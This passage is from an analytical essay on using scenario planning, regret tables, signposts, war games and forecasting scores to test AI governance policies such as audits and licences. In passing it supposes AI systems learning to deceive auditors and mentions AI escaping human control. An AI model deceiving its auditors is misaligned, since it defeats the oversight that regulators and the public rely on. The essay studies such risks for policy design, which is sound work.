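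The reasons in the cells are more useful than a list of passes and failures. Required audits fail under rapid progress because there are too few auditors, so the official could pay to train more auditors instead of dropping the policy.

Wind-tunnelling depends on what the participants think of. *Stress-testing university AI governance* (2026) proposes a stricter procedure for testing universities' rules on AI. Researchers describe a situation in detail, including who acts, with what data and under whose oversight, and then make the AI more independent in three steps. At first it helps a person who stays in control. Next it carries out a limited task, and a person reviews the result. Finally it acts on standing authority with little review at the time. At each step the researchers check whether the rules still make somebody accountable. The same test could expose a gap in an audit law. A law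 that required an audit of every new model, for example, might not cover a system that kept learning after its audit.

A language model can also write the scenarios. Barnett, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2024), in *Simulating Policy Impacts*, had GPT-4 write 150 short stories about harms from AI in the media and rewrite each one as if the transparency rules in Article 50 of the EU's AI Act were in force. They discarded 33 pairs that did not fit, and 234 people rated the rest. The raters thought the law would reduce harm to jobs and well-being but do little for security or social cohesion.

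GPT-4 imagined both the harms and the law's effect on them, so the ratings measure how people judged its stories, not how the law would work. The stories were also set in the United States, where the EU's law does not apply in the same way. Barnett and colleagues recommend the method as a cheap first step before experiments or pilot schemes, which seems the right use for it.

Testing policies becomes difficult when there are many uncertainties. Convergence Analysis, a research organisation that applies scenario planning to existential risk from AI (the risk of human extinction or a permanent disaster of similar scale), says straightforward reasoning works for up to about four to six. It gives the example of a study of EU competition law by Hua and Belfield, in which the uncertainties produced 486 combinations. Hua and Belfield tested the law against each uncertainty separately. This kept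 the work manageable but could miss the effects of combinations. For instance, the early arrival of human-level AI might be welcome if making it safe proves easy, but disastrous if it proves hard.

### Finding a policy that works tolerably everywhere

A policy is robust if it performs acceptably in every scenario, even if another policy would be better in some of them. To compare policies in this way, the official can replace the descriptions with scores from 0 to 10. These are invented:

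| | Progress slows | Progress is steady | Progress speeds up | Worst score | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary audits | 8 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 7 |
| Required audits | 6 | 7 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Licences | 2 | 6 | 8 | 2 | 6 |

Regret is the gap between a policy's score and the best score in the same scenario. If progress slows, licences score 2 and the best policy, voluntary audits, scores 8, so the regret from choosing licences is 6. Required audits have the highest worst-case score and the smallest maximum regret, so they are the robust choice by either rule.

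But a robust choice is not always the best one on average. If the official thought there was a 50 per cent chance that progress would speed up, a 30 per cent chance that it would stay steady and a 20 per cent chance that it would slow, licences would have an average score of 6.2 and required audits 5.3. She might still choose required audits, accepting a lower average score to avoid a very bad result.

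The result also depends on which scenarios are in the table. Suppose a colleague adds one in which AI systems learn to deceive auditors, and both kinds of audit score 0 while licences score 3. Licences now have the highest worst score, but required audits still have the smallest maximum regret, so the two rules now give different results.

*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) uses many AI scenarios to derive the capabilities that a government would need in an emergency. It rates them with pass-or-fail tests instead of a total score. For example, a measure passes one test if it helps and its only cost is that of running it. The tests prevent a large benefit in one scenario from hiding serious harm in another, as it could in a total.

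RAND's 2026 review, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, also recommends investments that would be useful whether advanced AI arrives in 2030 or 2050. These include technical experts in government, the ability to evaluate AI systems, ways to track progress, and forums for international coordination. RAND contrasts them with policies that make sense only on a particular timeline, such as strict near-term safety requirements if advanced AI will come soon, or waiting to see how AI affects jobs if it will come later.

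This advice is sensible, but it settles only the easier choices. Few people object to more expertise, whereas licences would help a great deal in some futures and do harm in others. RAND acknowledges that preparing for speculative dangers takes money away from present ones, and that badly designed rules can favour large companies. Its researchers also warn that people can justify almost any precaution by pointing to an unlikely catastrophe.

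### Deciding in advance what would change the plan

The official doesn't have to keep the same policy until 2030. She can choose signposts for each scenario and change course when one appears. The next table gives invented scores for starting with each policy and moving to a better one after a signpost:

| Starting policy | Progress slows | Progress is steady | Progress speeds up |
|---|---|---|---|
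| Voluntary audits | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| Required audits | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Licences | 4 | 6 | 8 |

Required audits now score 7 under rapid progress, up from 4, because a new licensing agency could use the existing inspectors and their reports. A government that began with voluntary audits would have to build the agency from almost nothing. Licensing would still be hard to undo if progress slows, because companies that hold licences may defend the system.

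RAND suggests two signposts for advanced AI arriving early. One is an AI system that can independently complete software projects lasting several weeks. The other is AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. Either would be a reason to revise plans that assume advanced AI is far off. Cremer and Whittlestone's canaries are signposts for earlier stages of progress.

RAND also proposes choosing signposts to suit each policy. Security measures should depend on what AI systems can do in tests before release. Help for workers can wait until job losses are measured, but the government has to set up retraining programmes and unemployment funds beforehand. Support for research should continue regardless of the forecasts. In this approach, planners use forecasts to decide which scenarios to prepare for and don't tie their plans to a single date.

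Signposts can mislead. Suppose progress has a 20 per cent chance of speeding up, and a certain signpost would appear in 80 per cent of the futures where it does and 20 per cent of those where it doesn't. When the signpost appears, the chance of rapid progress rises only to 50 per cent, because 0.2 × 0.8 and 0.8 × 0.2 are equal, so half of the alarms would be false. The official might still be right to act. Using the scores for fixed policies, and ignoring any drawbacks of switching, required audits are at least as good as licences when the chance of rapid progress is 20 per cent, and licences are at least as good as audits when it is 50 per cent, however the remaining chance is divided among the other scenarios.

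She also has to be able to observe the signpost. AI companies are best placed to know how much of their research AI has automated, but RAND notes that they may not want to share the figure with competitors or regulators. Required audits could give the government access to it, which is another reason to start with audits.

RAND is wary of "trip wires" that set off an automatic response. AI systems have passed professional examinations and topped difficult benchmarks, but no single milestone has caused a dramatic change in policy. People often dispute a milestone's significance when it arrives, and the right response depends on circumstances that nobody foresaw. RAND therefore wants signposts to prompt a new assessment. Officials might meet to make that assessment but change nothing. A plan could reduce this risk by naming the person who must respond, the options to be considered and the deadline.

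RAND's researchers disclose that language models wrote most of the text. The researchers supplied the outlines, checked and revised the drafts, and corrected mistakes, including citations to nonexistent papers. They found no sign that the models' errors pushed the analysis in one direction, but acknowledged that different models could share blind spots. RAND did not test the recommendations on any government's decisions, so they are best read as a careful synthesis of existing work.

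### How four organisations chose their scenarios

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, has published a detailed account of how it selected the five scenarios by Özcan, Juijn and colleagues mentioned earlier: Plateau, Big AI, Diplomacy, Arms Race and Takeoff. CFG's *The future of AI* presents them along two axes, whether progress is fast or gradual and whether one actor or several control advanced AI. Each scenario has two endings.

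CFG settled on the axes late in the process. It began with 25 factors and reduced them to nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI speeds up AI research at least threefold and whether at least 20 countries or regions, including the United States, the EU and China, sign a binding safety agreement. Nine yes-or-no questions give 2⁹ = 512 combinations of answers. CFG then removed combinations it considered inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. The four rules it describes would leave 210, so it must have cut those to about ten by judging which futures were alike.

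Some of the removals could bias a policy test. CFG left out futures in which powerful open-weight models (models that anyone can download and modify) cause no large-scale harm. It did not think these futures unlikely, but considered misuse more relevant to policy. A government that used the remaining scenarios to test a ban on such models would see the harm prevented but little of the benefit lost. One ending, "A bright winter", partly corrects this, but the open models in it are mostly small or old.

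Twenty experts from universities, civil society and government commented on the drafts. CFG excluded people with direct ties to industry to keep the group independent of commercial interests, but this also meant losing their knowledge of how companies make decisions. CFG had assumed that an arms race would lead to open conflict, but in response to the comments it added an ending in which the rivals settle into a long, hostile peace. It did not assign probabilities to the scenarios.

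CFG's *The closing window for AI governance* recommends more technical expertise throughout government, faster ways to revise policy, and scenario exercises that include specific numerical projections. CFG drew these recommendations from themes common to the scenarios, such as the speed of change, and did not score policies in each scenario. CFG notes that the EU's AI Act took more than three years to pass, so a signpost that gives one year's warning is of little use unless a law is already drafted.

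In 2024, the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, used a two-by-two matrix. Its planners asked how far global AI governance prioritizes safety and responsibility, and how far it prioritizes inclusion and access. One scenario achieves both aims, two achieve one at the expense of the other, and the worst achieves neither. The four scenarios are separate outcomes, and the implied advice is to pursue both aims together.

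These axes suit a discussion of goals better than a test of policies, because they describe whether policy has succeeded. For example, an audit law that makes AI safe belongs in a safe quadrant by definition. An official who wants to find out what could make the law fail needs axes based on factors she doesn't control, such as the pace of progress.

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, compared four ways in which governments could respond to advanced AI. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that considers human extinction a likely result of the present course. They based the scenarios partly on other people's proposals and rated the risks themselves:

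| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting bad regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Off Switch and Halt:** countries build the means to stop dangerous AI work, then use them | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| **US National Project:** the US government races to control advanced AI | High | Low | High | High |
| **Light-Touch:** companies continue with little regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
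| **Threat of Sabotage:** countries hold one another back by threatening to sabotage AI projects | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

With these ratings, no other scenario beats Off Switch and Halt on any of the four risks, so Barnett and Scher do not need to decide which risk matters most. They recommend building the off switch now and list about 400 research questions, many of them about how to make the switch work. They also argue that building it is a robust choice, because even people who doubt that AI will escape human control might want governments to be able to stop a project that could help terrorists.

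But a government can only choose to attempt an international halt, and the attempt may fail. Barnett and Scher list difficulty as one of the scenario's drawbacks. If a failed attempt would leave the world in Light-Touch, the government needs to know how likely failure is and how much time it would lose. If failure could lead to Threat of Sabotage, the government also needs to know the risk of war. The ratings of the four scenarios don't provide this information.

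A map could help here, and Barnett and Scher drew a "rough tree" of how one scenario might turn into another. They also ask what would help governments move from a national project, or from mutual threats, to an off switch. The tree assumes that the world avoids catastrophe at every step, so it omits the failures a government would most want to see. They acknowledge that the tree is simplified and that many more links are possible.

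Convergence Analysis produced advice on method, written by one researcher, rather than a finished set of scenarios. The advice is to judge each policy by the ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe and by "theories of victory", which describe how people could avoid one. A theory of victory should reduce the danger over time. If the risk stayed at 1 per cent a year, the chance of a catastrophe within a century would be about 63 per cent (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). A policy that only holds the risk steady can therefore help gain time but is not enough in the long run.

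Convergence Analysis also founded the AI Scenarios Network, an informal study group whose members comment on one another's scenarios. It does not link scenarios in a graph. CFG took part, and also consulted people from Convergence Analysis and the project that wrote AI 2027. Similar ideas in these groups' scenarios are therefore not independent evidence that the ideas are right.

### Using role-play to find missing links

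Someone mapping scenarios has to guess how a rival government would react to a policy, whereas in a role-playing game another person plays that government and reacts for her own reasons. In *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures*, Avin (2024) compared role-play with tools such as fiction, expert surveys and trend data, and concluded that realistic, well-informed role-play had received too little attention. He also warned that role-play depends heavily on the facilitator and the available expertise, and that gaps in the players' knowledge can derail it.

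That idea led to Intelligence Rising, a game in which players represent the United States, China and large technology companies as they compete to build extremely powerful AI. It began in 2018 as a free-form exercise and acquired fixed rules the following year. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, describe what the three lead facilitators learned from 43 games, with almost 200 hours of play, between 2020 and 2024. An outside specialist questioned the facilitators to draw out the patterns they had seen. Several of these would make useful arrows on a map:

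- Falling behind in the race can lead to war. The losing side often used military force to stop the winner from deploying its AI.
- Competition leads to theft. Players regularly stole model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI system) or secret techniques.
- Competition also weakens safety inside companies, even while they assure governments that safety comes first.
- A disruption to the supply of chips slows AI progress without stopping it, and makes relations between countries less stable.

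The first pattern could change which policy the official chooses. Licences scored well under rapid progress because the government could stop a dangerous project. If American developers waited for licences while their rivals went ahead, American players might respond with sabotage or force. The official might then give licences a lower score unless other countries adopted them too.

The games also made the facilitators much more worried about a war over AI, and led them to think that a good outcome often requires an agreement in which countries with opposing ideologies guarantee one another's autonomy. In the games, cooperation usually happened only when governments imposed it, and players often deceived one another even after reaching an agreement.

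How often these events happened in the games is poor evidence of how often they would happen in reality. The designers set the game up as a race, so players were likely to race. The players are also not the leaders they represent. Even American players found it hard to switch between playing a Democratic and a Republican president, and players probably know less about the Chinese leadership than Americans know about their own parties. The main findings are also the recollections of just three people who ran the games. An official can still use the findings to add possible arrows to a map, and then ask specialists and forecasters whether each arrow is realistic.

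### Why governance exercises seldom use networks

Most AI governance exercises use a few separate scenarios rather than a network. CFG's scenarios come closer to a network than most, because some share an opening and then branch. In Plateau, a fictional company bets on an enormous training run in 2027. If the run disappoints, investment collapses and people adapt to modest, widely available AI. If it succeeds, a rival releases a similar model, outsiders remove its safeguards, and a wave of automated hacking follows. These branches form a small tree, with the result of the training run as a clear signpost. The tree doesn't show how events in Plateau could lead into the Arms Race or Diplomacy scenarios.

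One explanation is that policymakers want short stories. To avoid overwhelming its readers, CFG aimed for about ten futures and gave each a memorable name. An official with half an hour can read one of these stories but would struggle with a graph of 50 events.

This explains what organisations publish better than it explains how they analyse scenarios. CFG's notes contain many of the causal links needed for a map, such as that public anger would make an international agreement more likely, and that poor security at AI companies would make powerful models more likely to leak. CFG left these causes out of its nine main questions because it wanted the questions to be as independent of one another as possible. It could have kept the links in its own analysis and still published ten short stories.

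The other explanation is that nobody has shown that networks are worth the effort. Convergence Analysis calls the Modeling Transformative AI Risks project's graph relatively fragile, because it takes a lot of work to set up correctly and a simple diagram of causes may not capture such complex events. This explanation seems stronger. An organisation could hide a network's complexity from its readers, but it would still have to build the network, and no published comparison shows that a network leads to better policies than a few good stories.

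Separate scenarios have not clearly proved their worth to AI policy either. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* argues that AI scenarios remain underused because nothing turns them into statements of what a government must be able to do. It criticises the British government's *AI Scenarios 2030* for concentrating on possible worlds instead of action. In the best-known success story, which Gruetzemacher and colleagues repeat, scenario planning helped Shell do much better than other oil companies in the 1973 oil crisis. Even if it is true, that success may not carry over to AI policy, because an oil company can change its investments by itself, while a new AI law needs the agreement of many people who never saw the scenarios.

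Organisers could find out more by asking officials to rank several policies before and after an exercise, and by checking a year later what the officials' departments did. If they gave some departments a network and others only the short stories, they could also learn whether the arrows made any difference.

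## What building scenarios does to people's judgement

A scenario exercise may change how its participants think even if none of the scenarios comes true. An official who spends a day working through AI scenarios might notice dangers she had overlooked, but she might also start to believe a story because she has heard it in detail.

The success of organisations that use scenarios doesn't show which effect is stronger. *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014) cites a study in which companies that used scenario planning grew faster and earned more, but this may be because strong companies are more likely to use it. *Towards a (Pragmatic) Science of Strategic Intervention* calls the many published success stories extremely weak evidence and recommends studying failures as well. The few existing experiments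 are more informative.

### Why detail makes a story feel likelier

Every extra link makes a path less likely. Even if each link has a 90 per cent chance of holding once the earlier ones have held, a seven-link path has a less than 50 per cent chance of holding, and a ten-link path has about a 35 per cent chance.

People often judge a detailed scenario to be more likely than a single event within it. Someone who doubts that Congress will pass a law on frontier AI may find it easier to believe that a cyberattack will shut down hospitals, voters will be furious and Congress will pass a law. The second claim includes the first, so it cannot be more likely. Psychologists call this mistake the conjunction fallacy. The attack and the anger give Congress a reason to act, which makes the law easier to imagine, but both must also happen for the scenario to come true.

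Wright, Meadows and colleagues (2017), in *Improving scenario methodology*, see the fallacy as support for the economist George Shackle's view that decisions depend more on plausibility than on probability. Even if people do decide this way, an official dividing a budget between two dangers makes a mistake if she gives more to the one with the better story. Wright and colleagues also mention a concern that detailed scenarios of the near future may seem too plausible because people build them largely from memory. Scenarios about AI in the next two or three years could easily have this effect, since they involve familiar companies and politicians.

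People also tend to judge a possibility more likely when somebody splits it into parts, which is called the unpacking effect. An official might put the chance of a federal law by the end of 2028 at 30 per cent. If a colleague then asked her separately about a law with an incident, a law with audit standards but no incident, and a law with neither, she might answer 25, 12 and 8 per cent, which add up to 45.

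The higher figure may be the better one, if the questions reminded her that Congress could act without an incident. But if she keeps it, she has to lower the chance of no law from 70 to 55 per cent. Otherwise her probabilities add up to 115 per cent.

### Tetlock's experiments with political experts

In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Philip Tetlock reported the results of testing scenario exercises on political experts. Consultants were selling such exercises as a cure for overconfidence. Tetlock asked the experts to imagine various ways Canada might break up and various futures for the Japanese economy.

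According to Econlib (2006), the experts' probabilities added up to about 100 per cent before the scenario exercise. Afterwards, the average expert's probabilities for Canada's possible futures added up to 158 per cent. The experts also raised their probabilities for events that did not happen. Tetlock's explanation was that the exercise had turned a vague idea, the end of Canada, into a series of vivid stories, such as one in which Quebec secedes, the Maritime provinces stay close to Ontario and Alberta explores ties with the United States. The more of these stories an expert pictured, the harder it was to keep the other possibilities in mind.

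Tetlock divided his experts into "hedgehogs", who explain most things with one big theory, and "foxes", who combine many ideas and hold them tentatively. Foxes were generally better forecasters and more willing to change their minds. Collins's *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* reports that when events surprised them, foxes revised their beliefs by 59 per cent of the amount probability theory required, compared with 19 per cent for hedgehogs.

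Overcoming Bias' *Foxes vs Hedgehogs* reports that this openness made foxes less accurate in the scenario exercises, while hedgehogs dismissed scenarios that didn't fit their theories and stayed as accurate as before. Econlib adds that the worst affected were foxes who specialised in the subject, perhaps because specialists can supply more convincing details. An organiser would want such open-minded specialists at a workshop on AI.

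Probabilities that add up to 158 per cent are a mistake whatever happened to Canada. The finding that the exercise reduced accuracy is less general, because it depends on the cases Tetlock chose. If Canada had broken up, an exercise that made a break-up seem more likely might have improved the experts' scores.

Dividing every figure by 1.58 would make the total 100 per cent, but it would not correct the distortion. Suppose an expert began with an 80 per cent chance that Canada would stay united and a 20 per cent chance that it would break up. After the exercise, she gives 78 per cent to unity and a total of 80 per cent to several kinds of break-up. Dividing by 1.58 turns these into 49 and 51 per cent. Her estimate of the chance of a break-up has still more than doubled because she imagined more ways it could happen.

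### Experiments that favour scenarios

Schoemaker's *Multiple Scenario Development* (1993) reports a more favourable result. MBA students chose business issues and forecast quantities such as profit margin or market share, with a range around each forecast. They gave wider ranges after using scenarios, which suggests that they had become less confident.

Schoemaker thought scenarios worked by using one bias against another. A detailed story makes an unusual future believable, which counteracts people's overconfidence in the future they expect. If he was right, scenarios help through the same vivid detail that inflated the probabilities Tetlock's experts gave.

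Widening a forecast range improves it only if the range was too narrow. If a forecaster is 90 per cent sure of each of her ranges, nine out of ten should contain the true value. If only six do, she should widen them, but if nine already do, wider ranges only make her forecasts less useful.

Schoemaker's experiments also lacked a control group. Kuhn and Sniezek included one in a 1996 experiment with psychology undergraduates and found the opposite. The students forecast such things as the murder rate in Chicago and the world's population over five decades, and those who had read scenarios were more confident than those who had not. Phadnis and colleagues suggest that the different results might be due to the control group, or to the MBA students knowing more about their subject.

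Meissner and Wulf (2013), in *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning*, tested 252 graduate management students for framing bias, the tendency to judge the same facts differently when they are worded differently. For example, an official might approve an audit that catches 90 per cent of dangerous faults but reject one that misses 10 per cent. Scenario planning reduced this bias. It also improved decision quality more than traditional planning tools did, but the students rated that quality themselves, so they may only have felt better about their choices. The framing result is more useful for AI policy, where companies and campaigners describe the same risks to officials in different words.

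Scenarios may also help people abandon a plan that has stopped working. In Healey and Hodgkinson's *Overcoming strategic persistence* (2024), people played a business simulation over several rounds and had to change strategy to succeed. Analysing several scenarios helped them switch. According to the abstract, it did so by strengthening their belief in a new strategy, and the effect depended on how well they had been doing before.

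The game rewarded change, while Tetlock's Canadian question rewarded experts who expected things to stay as they were. Both results are consistent with the idea that scenarios make people take change more seriously. Whether that helps depends on how much change is coming, which the participants don't know in advance.

### Transport experts and 30-year investments

Students may be easier to influence than experienced people, so Phadnis and colleagues ran workshops for three American transport agencies. The participants, whom the agencies had invited for their knowledge, included company executives, government planners and academics. They judged possible investments in roads, railways and ports over the next 30 years.

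For the first two workshops, each expert filled in a questionnaire a few days beforehand and received one scenario, assigned at random within each type of organisation. In the morning, experts with the same scenario discussed it and rated the investments, then answered the questionnaire again. After lunch, everyone saw all the scenarios, compared the ratings and answered the questionnaire a third time.

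The experts' overall confidence hardly changed. At a port authority's workshop, 198 of 285 judgements changed between the first and last questionnaires, but average confidence was 81 per cent both times. At a state transport department, 189 of 343 judgements changed, again with no clear shift in confidence. Some of these changes would probably have happened without the scenarios, because people rarely answer a long questionnaire the same way twice, but there was no control group to show how many.

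The morning sessions had a clearer effect. When the port's experts changed their judgement of an investment their group had found useful in its scenario, 63 per cent of the changes favoured the investment, compared with 47 per cent across all investments. When the group had found the investment wasteful, 69 per cent of the changes went against it, compared with 53 per cent across all investments.

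This shows that scenarios can influence experienced people, but the influence is not obviously good. The researchers assigned the scenarios at random, so an expert's scenario gave her no information about which future was coming. Two experts with the same views could have left the morning session with opposite recommendations because they had received different brochures.

Experts who had been certain at the start changed 37 per cent of their judgements, compared with 71 per cent for the whole group. The gap is partly because someone who is already certain can't become more certain, but it also suggests that a single exercise has the least effect on the people whose confidence most needs testing.

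In the third workshop, at a federal agency, 27 experts chose among four strategies for each of 13 kinds of infrastructure. The strategies ranged in flexibility from building specific projects to setting money aside for later decisions. After the experts had seen several scenarios, the share of choices for the least flexible strategy fell from 65 to 50 per cent, and the share for the two most flexible rose from 20 to 34 per cent. An AI agency might make a similar shift by training auditors who can examine many kinds of system before it commits to one detailed test.

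This result is promising but less certain than the statistics suggest. Phadnis and colleagues analysed 351 pairs of choices as if they were independent, but the pairs came from only 27 people, so a few people who changed their minds about everything could account for much of the shift. The questionnaire also identified which strategies were more flexible, which may have influenced the experts' choices.

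### Scenario training in a forecasting tournament

Finding out which transport investments were wise would have taken 30 years. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014), in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, could check forecasts much sooner, because their questions stayed open for an average of 102 days. In the tournament's first year, they randomly assigned 1,593 forecasters to scenario training, probability training or no training. Each course took about 45 minutes.

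The scenario course taught people to imagine new futures and draw decision trees. It also warned them against predicting too much change and against giving probabilities that add up to more than 100 per cent, the mistake made by experts whom Tetlock, one of the researchers, had studied earlier. The probability course taught people to ask how often similar events had happened before, average several estimates and beware of overconfidence.

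Both courses improved accuracy, and the probability course improved it more. The table shows Brier scores for questions that stayed open for at least a month. Each figure is a simple average across three groups: people who worked alone, people who worked alone but saw the crowd's forecasts, and teams. This version of the score adds the squared errors for every possible outcome, so it runs from 0 to 2, and lower is better.

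| Training | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.28 |
| Scenario | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| Probability | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.24 |

The scenario course helped mainly in the first week. Imagining alternatives may be most useful when there is little news to go on. If so, it could also help with AI governance, where many questions have no close precedent. But the course also taught rules for handling probabilities, and Collins notes in *Better forecasting* that it covered hidden assumptions and best and worst cases, so the scores don't show which part helped. In the second year, Mellers and colleagues kept only the probability course.

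### What the experiments imply for maps

These studies suggest that scenarios widen people's attention more reliably than they improve their probability estimates. An agency has reasonable grounds for using scenarios to get its staff to consider more futures, but the tournament results favour training in probability for making forecasts more accurate.

None of these experiments compared a map with separate stories, so any conclusion about maps is an inference. The transport experts shifted towards whichever future they had studied that morning. A map shows several routes on one sheet, so planners who use one may be less likely to become attached to a single story.

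A map also makes it easier to distinguish how likely an outcome is from how likely any one route to it is. If three independent routes could each lead to a federal law, and each has a 20 per cent chance of doing so, the chance of a law is 1 − 0.8³, or 49 per cent. Someone who has read only one of the three stories might reject it as unlikely and dismiss the law along with it. A map also shows when routes are not independent, as when all three begin with the same incident.

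But a map contains far more detail than three or four stories. A group using List's method collects about 200 events, each of which can make some outcome easier to imagine. The arrows also show how one event could lead to the next, but not the futures in which nothing follows. A facilitator could correct this by writing the running probability beside each node on a path. If each link had a probability of 90 per cent, the figures would be 90, 81, 73, 66 and so on, falling to 35 per cent after ten links.

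Calculating the probabilities with a Bayesian network prevents one of the errors in Tetlock's study, because the chances of a law and of no law always add up to 100 per cent. But the network can't correct inflated estimates. In the original three-event example, the chance of a law was 28 per cent. If the discussion led experts to raise all four of their conditional forecasts by 10 points, the chance would rise to 38 per cent, and there would be no contradiction from which anyone could spot the inflation. It would therefore be safer to get the final probabilities from forecasters who had not helped to draw the map.

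Background reading also matters. *There Is No Such Thing As Unbiased Scenario Planning* reports that, in studies with managers, executives and postgraduates, one-sided but real information about the business environment could dramatically change the scenarios people developed. A workshop that opened with the cyberattacks of 2026 might therefore produce a different map from one that opened with AI's contributions to medicine. An organiser with enough participants could give two groups different briefings and compare their maps. Events that appeared on only one map might be there because of the briefing.

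## How a scenario map can be scored

Experiments can show how a scenario exercise changes participants' judgement, but assessing the map they drew requires comparing it with what later happened.

A single story without a probability should not be scored, because it is not a prediction. A group that imagines a worldwide ban on frontier AI to stretch its thinking has made no mistake if no ban follows. Many planners would object to scoring any scenario for the same reason.

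People who draw a scenario map are claiming more than that its scenarios are possible. An arrow from an incident (I) to a federal law (S) is a claim that the incident would change the chance of a law. A group that keeps 45 scenarios and drops the rest is also claiming that those 45 matter most. Officials may spend money based on such claims, so it is fair to check them. Any claim that scenarios are useful whether or not they are right also needs evidence. The European Environment Agency's *Looking back on looking forward* (2009), a review of 52 studies, found little compelling evidence for the benefits people often claim.

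### Six checks

The table runs from the easiest check to the hardest, with examples from the maps of AI law used so far.

| Check | Example | What the grader needs |
|---|---|---|
| Did the dated events happen? | Was a federal law in force by the end of 2028? | Clear tests and public records |
| Were the probabilities calibrated? | Did about 70 per cent of the events rated at 70 per cent happen? | Many settled forecasts |
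| Did the map include what happened? | Did the law come about through an event that nobody had drawn? | A separate list of important events |
| Did events come in the mapped order? | Did accepted audit standards come before the law? | Dates |
| Did one event lead to another for the stated reason? | Did Congress act because the incident alarmed voters? | Drafts, votes and interviews |
| Did the signposts give warning in time? | Was there still time to train auditors? | The date of the warning and the time needed to respond |

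Even the first check can be awkward if the event is a proxy for something else. Suppose a node reads "AI comes within five points of human experts on MMLU", a test of knowledge in 57 subjects. RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that experts score around 90 per cent and that GPT-4 reached 86.4 per cent in 2023, so the event happened. But researchers found that GPT-4 could guess a missing answer option 57 per cent of the time, which suggests it may have seen test questions during training. The grader would have to mark the node as correct without knowing how close AI had come to the experts' knowledge.

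### Scoring the probabilities

The Brier score is the squared gap between a stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecast of 0.8 gets these scores:

- if the event happens, (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04;
- if it does not, (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64.

Lower is better, and a forecaster who always answers 50 per cent gets 0.25. (In the version behind the tournament scores given earlier, these figures would double.)

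A forecaster gets the lowest, and therefore best, expected score by stating the probability she believes. If she believes that an event has an 80 per cent chance and states 80, her expected score is 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. If she states 100 or 60 instead, it rises to 0.20.

One outcome cannot refute a forecast probability other than 0 or 100 per cent. Events with an 80 per cent chance should fail to happen one time in five. A grader can begin to draw conclusions from ten independent events forecast at 80 per cent. If the forecasts are right, five or fewer of the events will happen only about 3 per cent of the time. With 20 events, 12 or fewer would be about as unlikely, so the grader can detect a smaller error.

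A map with many dated events can be scored sooner than a set of scenarios that describes only a few end states. Four scenarios for 2035 produce one result, nine years from now, while a map with 45 dated events might produce 20 results by the end of 2028.

Those 20 results provide less evidence than 20 independent ones because the arrows link them. If a dozen nodes depend on the same law, one mistake about Congress will distort the forecasts for all of them. Conditional forecasts help to locate the mistake. For example, the forecaster gave an incident a 70 per cent chance, and gave a law a 40 per cent chance if the incident happened and 10 per cent if it didn't. If neither event happens, her forecast for the incident scores 0.49 and her forecast for a law without an incident scores 0.01, so her poor result comes from the incident forecast.

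Calibration alone is a low standard. A forecaster who gives every event a 50 per cent chance is perfectly calibrated if half of them happen, even though the forecasts don't distinguish the events that happen from those that don't. A low Brier score can also mean that the questions were easy. A forecaster who knows nothing about AI can give 5 per cent to each of 100 far-fetched events and will score 0.0025 if none of them happens. The grader should therefore compare the map's forecasts with other people's forecasts on the same questions.

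### What the map left out

To test coverage, someone who has not seen the map can list the period's most important events, and a grader can count how many appear on the map.

*Reviewing hindsight to sharpen foresight* (List, 2004) looked back at scenarios that planners had written for the year 2000. List later cited the study as an example of how the scope of a set of scenarios often proves too narrow in retrospect. He made the point in one sentence and gave no figure for how often this happens, but it concerns the first step of scenario planning, choosing the subject, where a mistake is hard to correct later. A group that chose "Congress and frontier AI" as its subject might leave no place on its map for a court ruling that changed how developers behave.

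The European Environment Agency cites two other reviews with similar findings. The Hart–Rudman Commission on US national security examined 20 scenario studies in 1999 and found that all of them tended to extrapolate current concerns. A comparison of 22 scenario studies found that none of the exercises based on computer models included a surprise. Planners who use two axes may deliberately remove surprises because they look inconsistent. Hudson Institute's *The Use of Scenarios* warns that history is likely to unfold in ways that most observers would find implausible.

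A map that included every possible outcome would pass the coverage test, so the grader also has to check how much the map ruled out. In the small morphological table for AI law, the group kept eight of 12 configurations. If the actual outcome is among the eight, the group deserves little credit, because eight chosen at random would contain it two times in three. If Congress requires outside audits when no standard exists, the group was wrong, because it ruled out that combination. A group that removed 99 per cent of its configurations and still kept the right one would deserve much more credit.

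### Order, reasons and warnings

On the map that includes insurers, the longest path runs from an incident (I) to the insurers' refusal (R), then to accepted standards (A) and a law (S). These four events make six pairs. If the standards came before the refusal but everything else followed the map, five of the six pairs would be in the right order. A random order would do at least as well one time in six, so this score is less impressive than it sounds. The grader should leave out pairs whose order is fixed by definition, such as a harm and the investigation into it.

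A scenario map can get the order of events right but the cause wrong. List's participants record who would make each link, by what means and why, so a grader can check the explanation as well as the order. Suppose they wrote that alarmed voters would push Congress to revise a bill after an incident. If a law passes six months after an incident, but party leaders had agreed on its text before the incident, that explanation is probably wrong. Dated drafts and changed votes would help settle this. Legislators' own accounts would help less, since legislators have reasons to present their motives well. The grader still has to judge whether Congress would have acted without the incident, because no document can prove that.

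In *Multiple pasts, converging presents, and alternative futures*, List describes networks that extend about as far into the past as into the future. Historians could check the arrows in the past half immediately. But the participants already knew how those events had turned out, so a high score on that half would be poor evidence of foresight.

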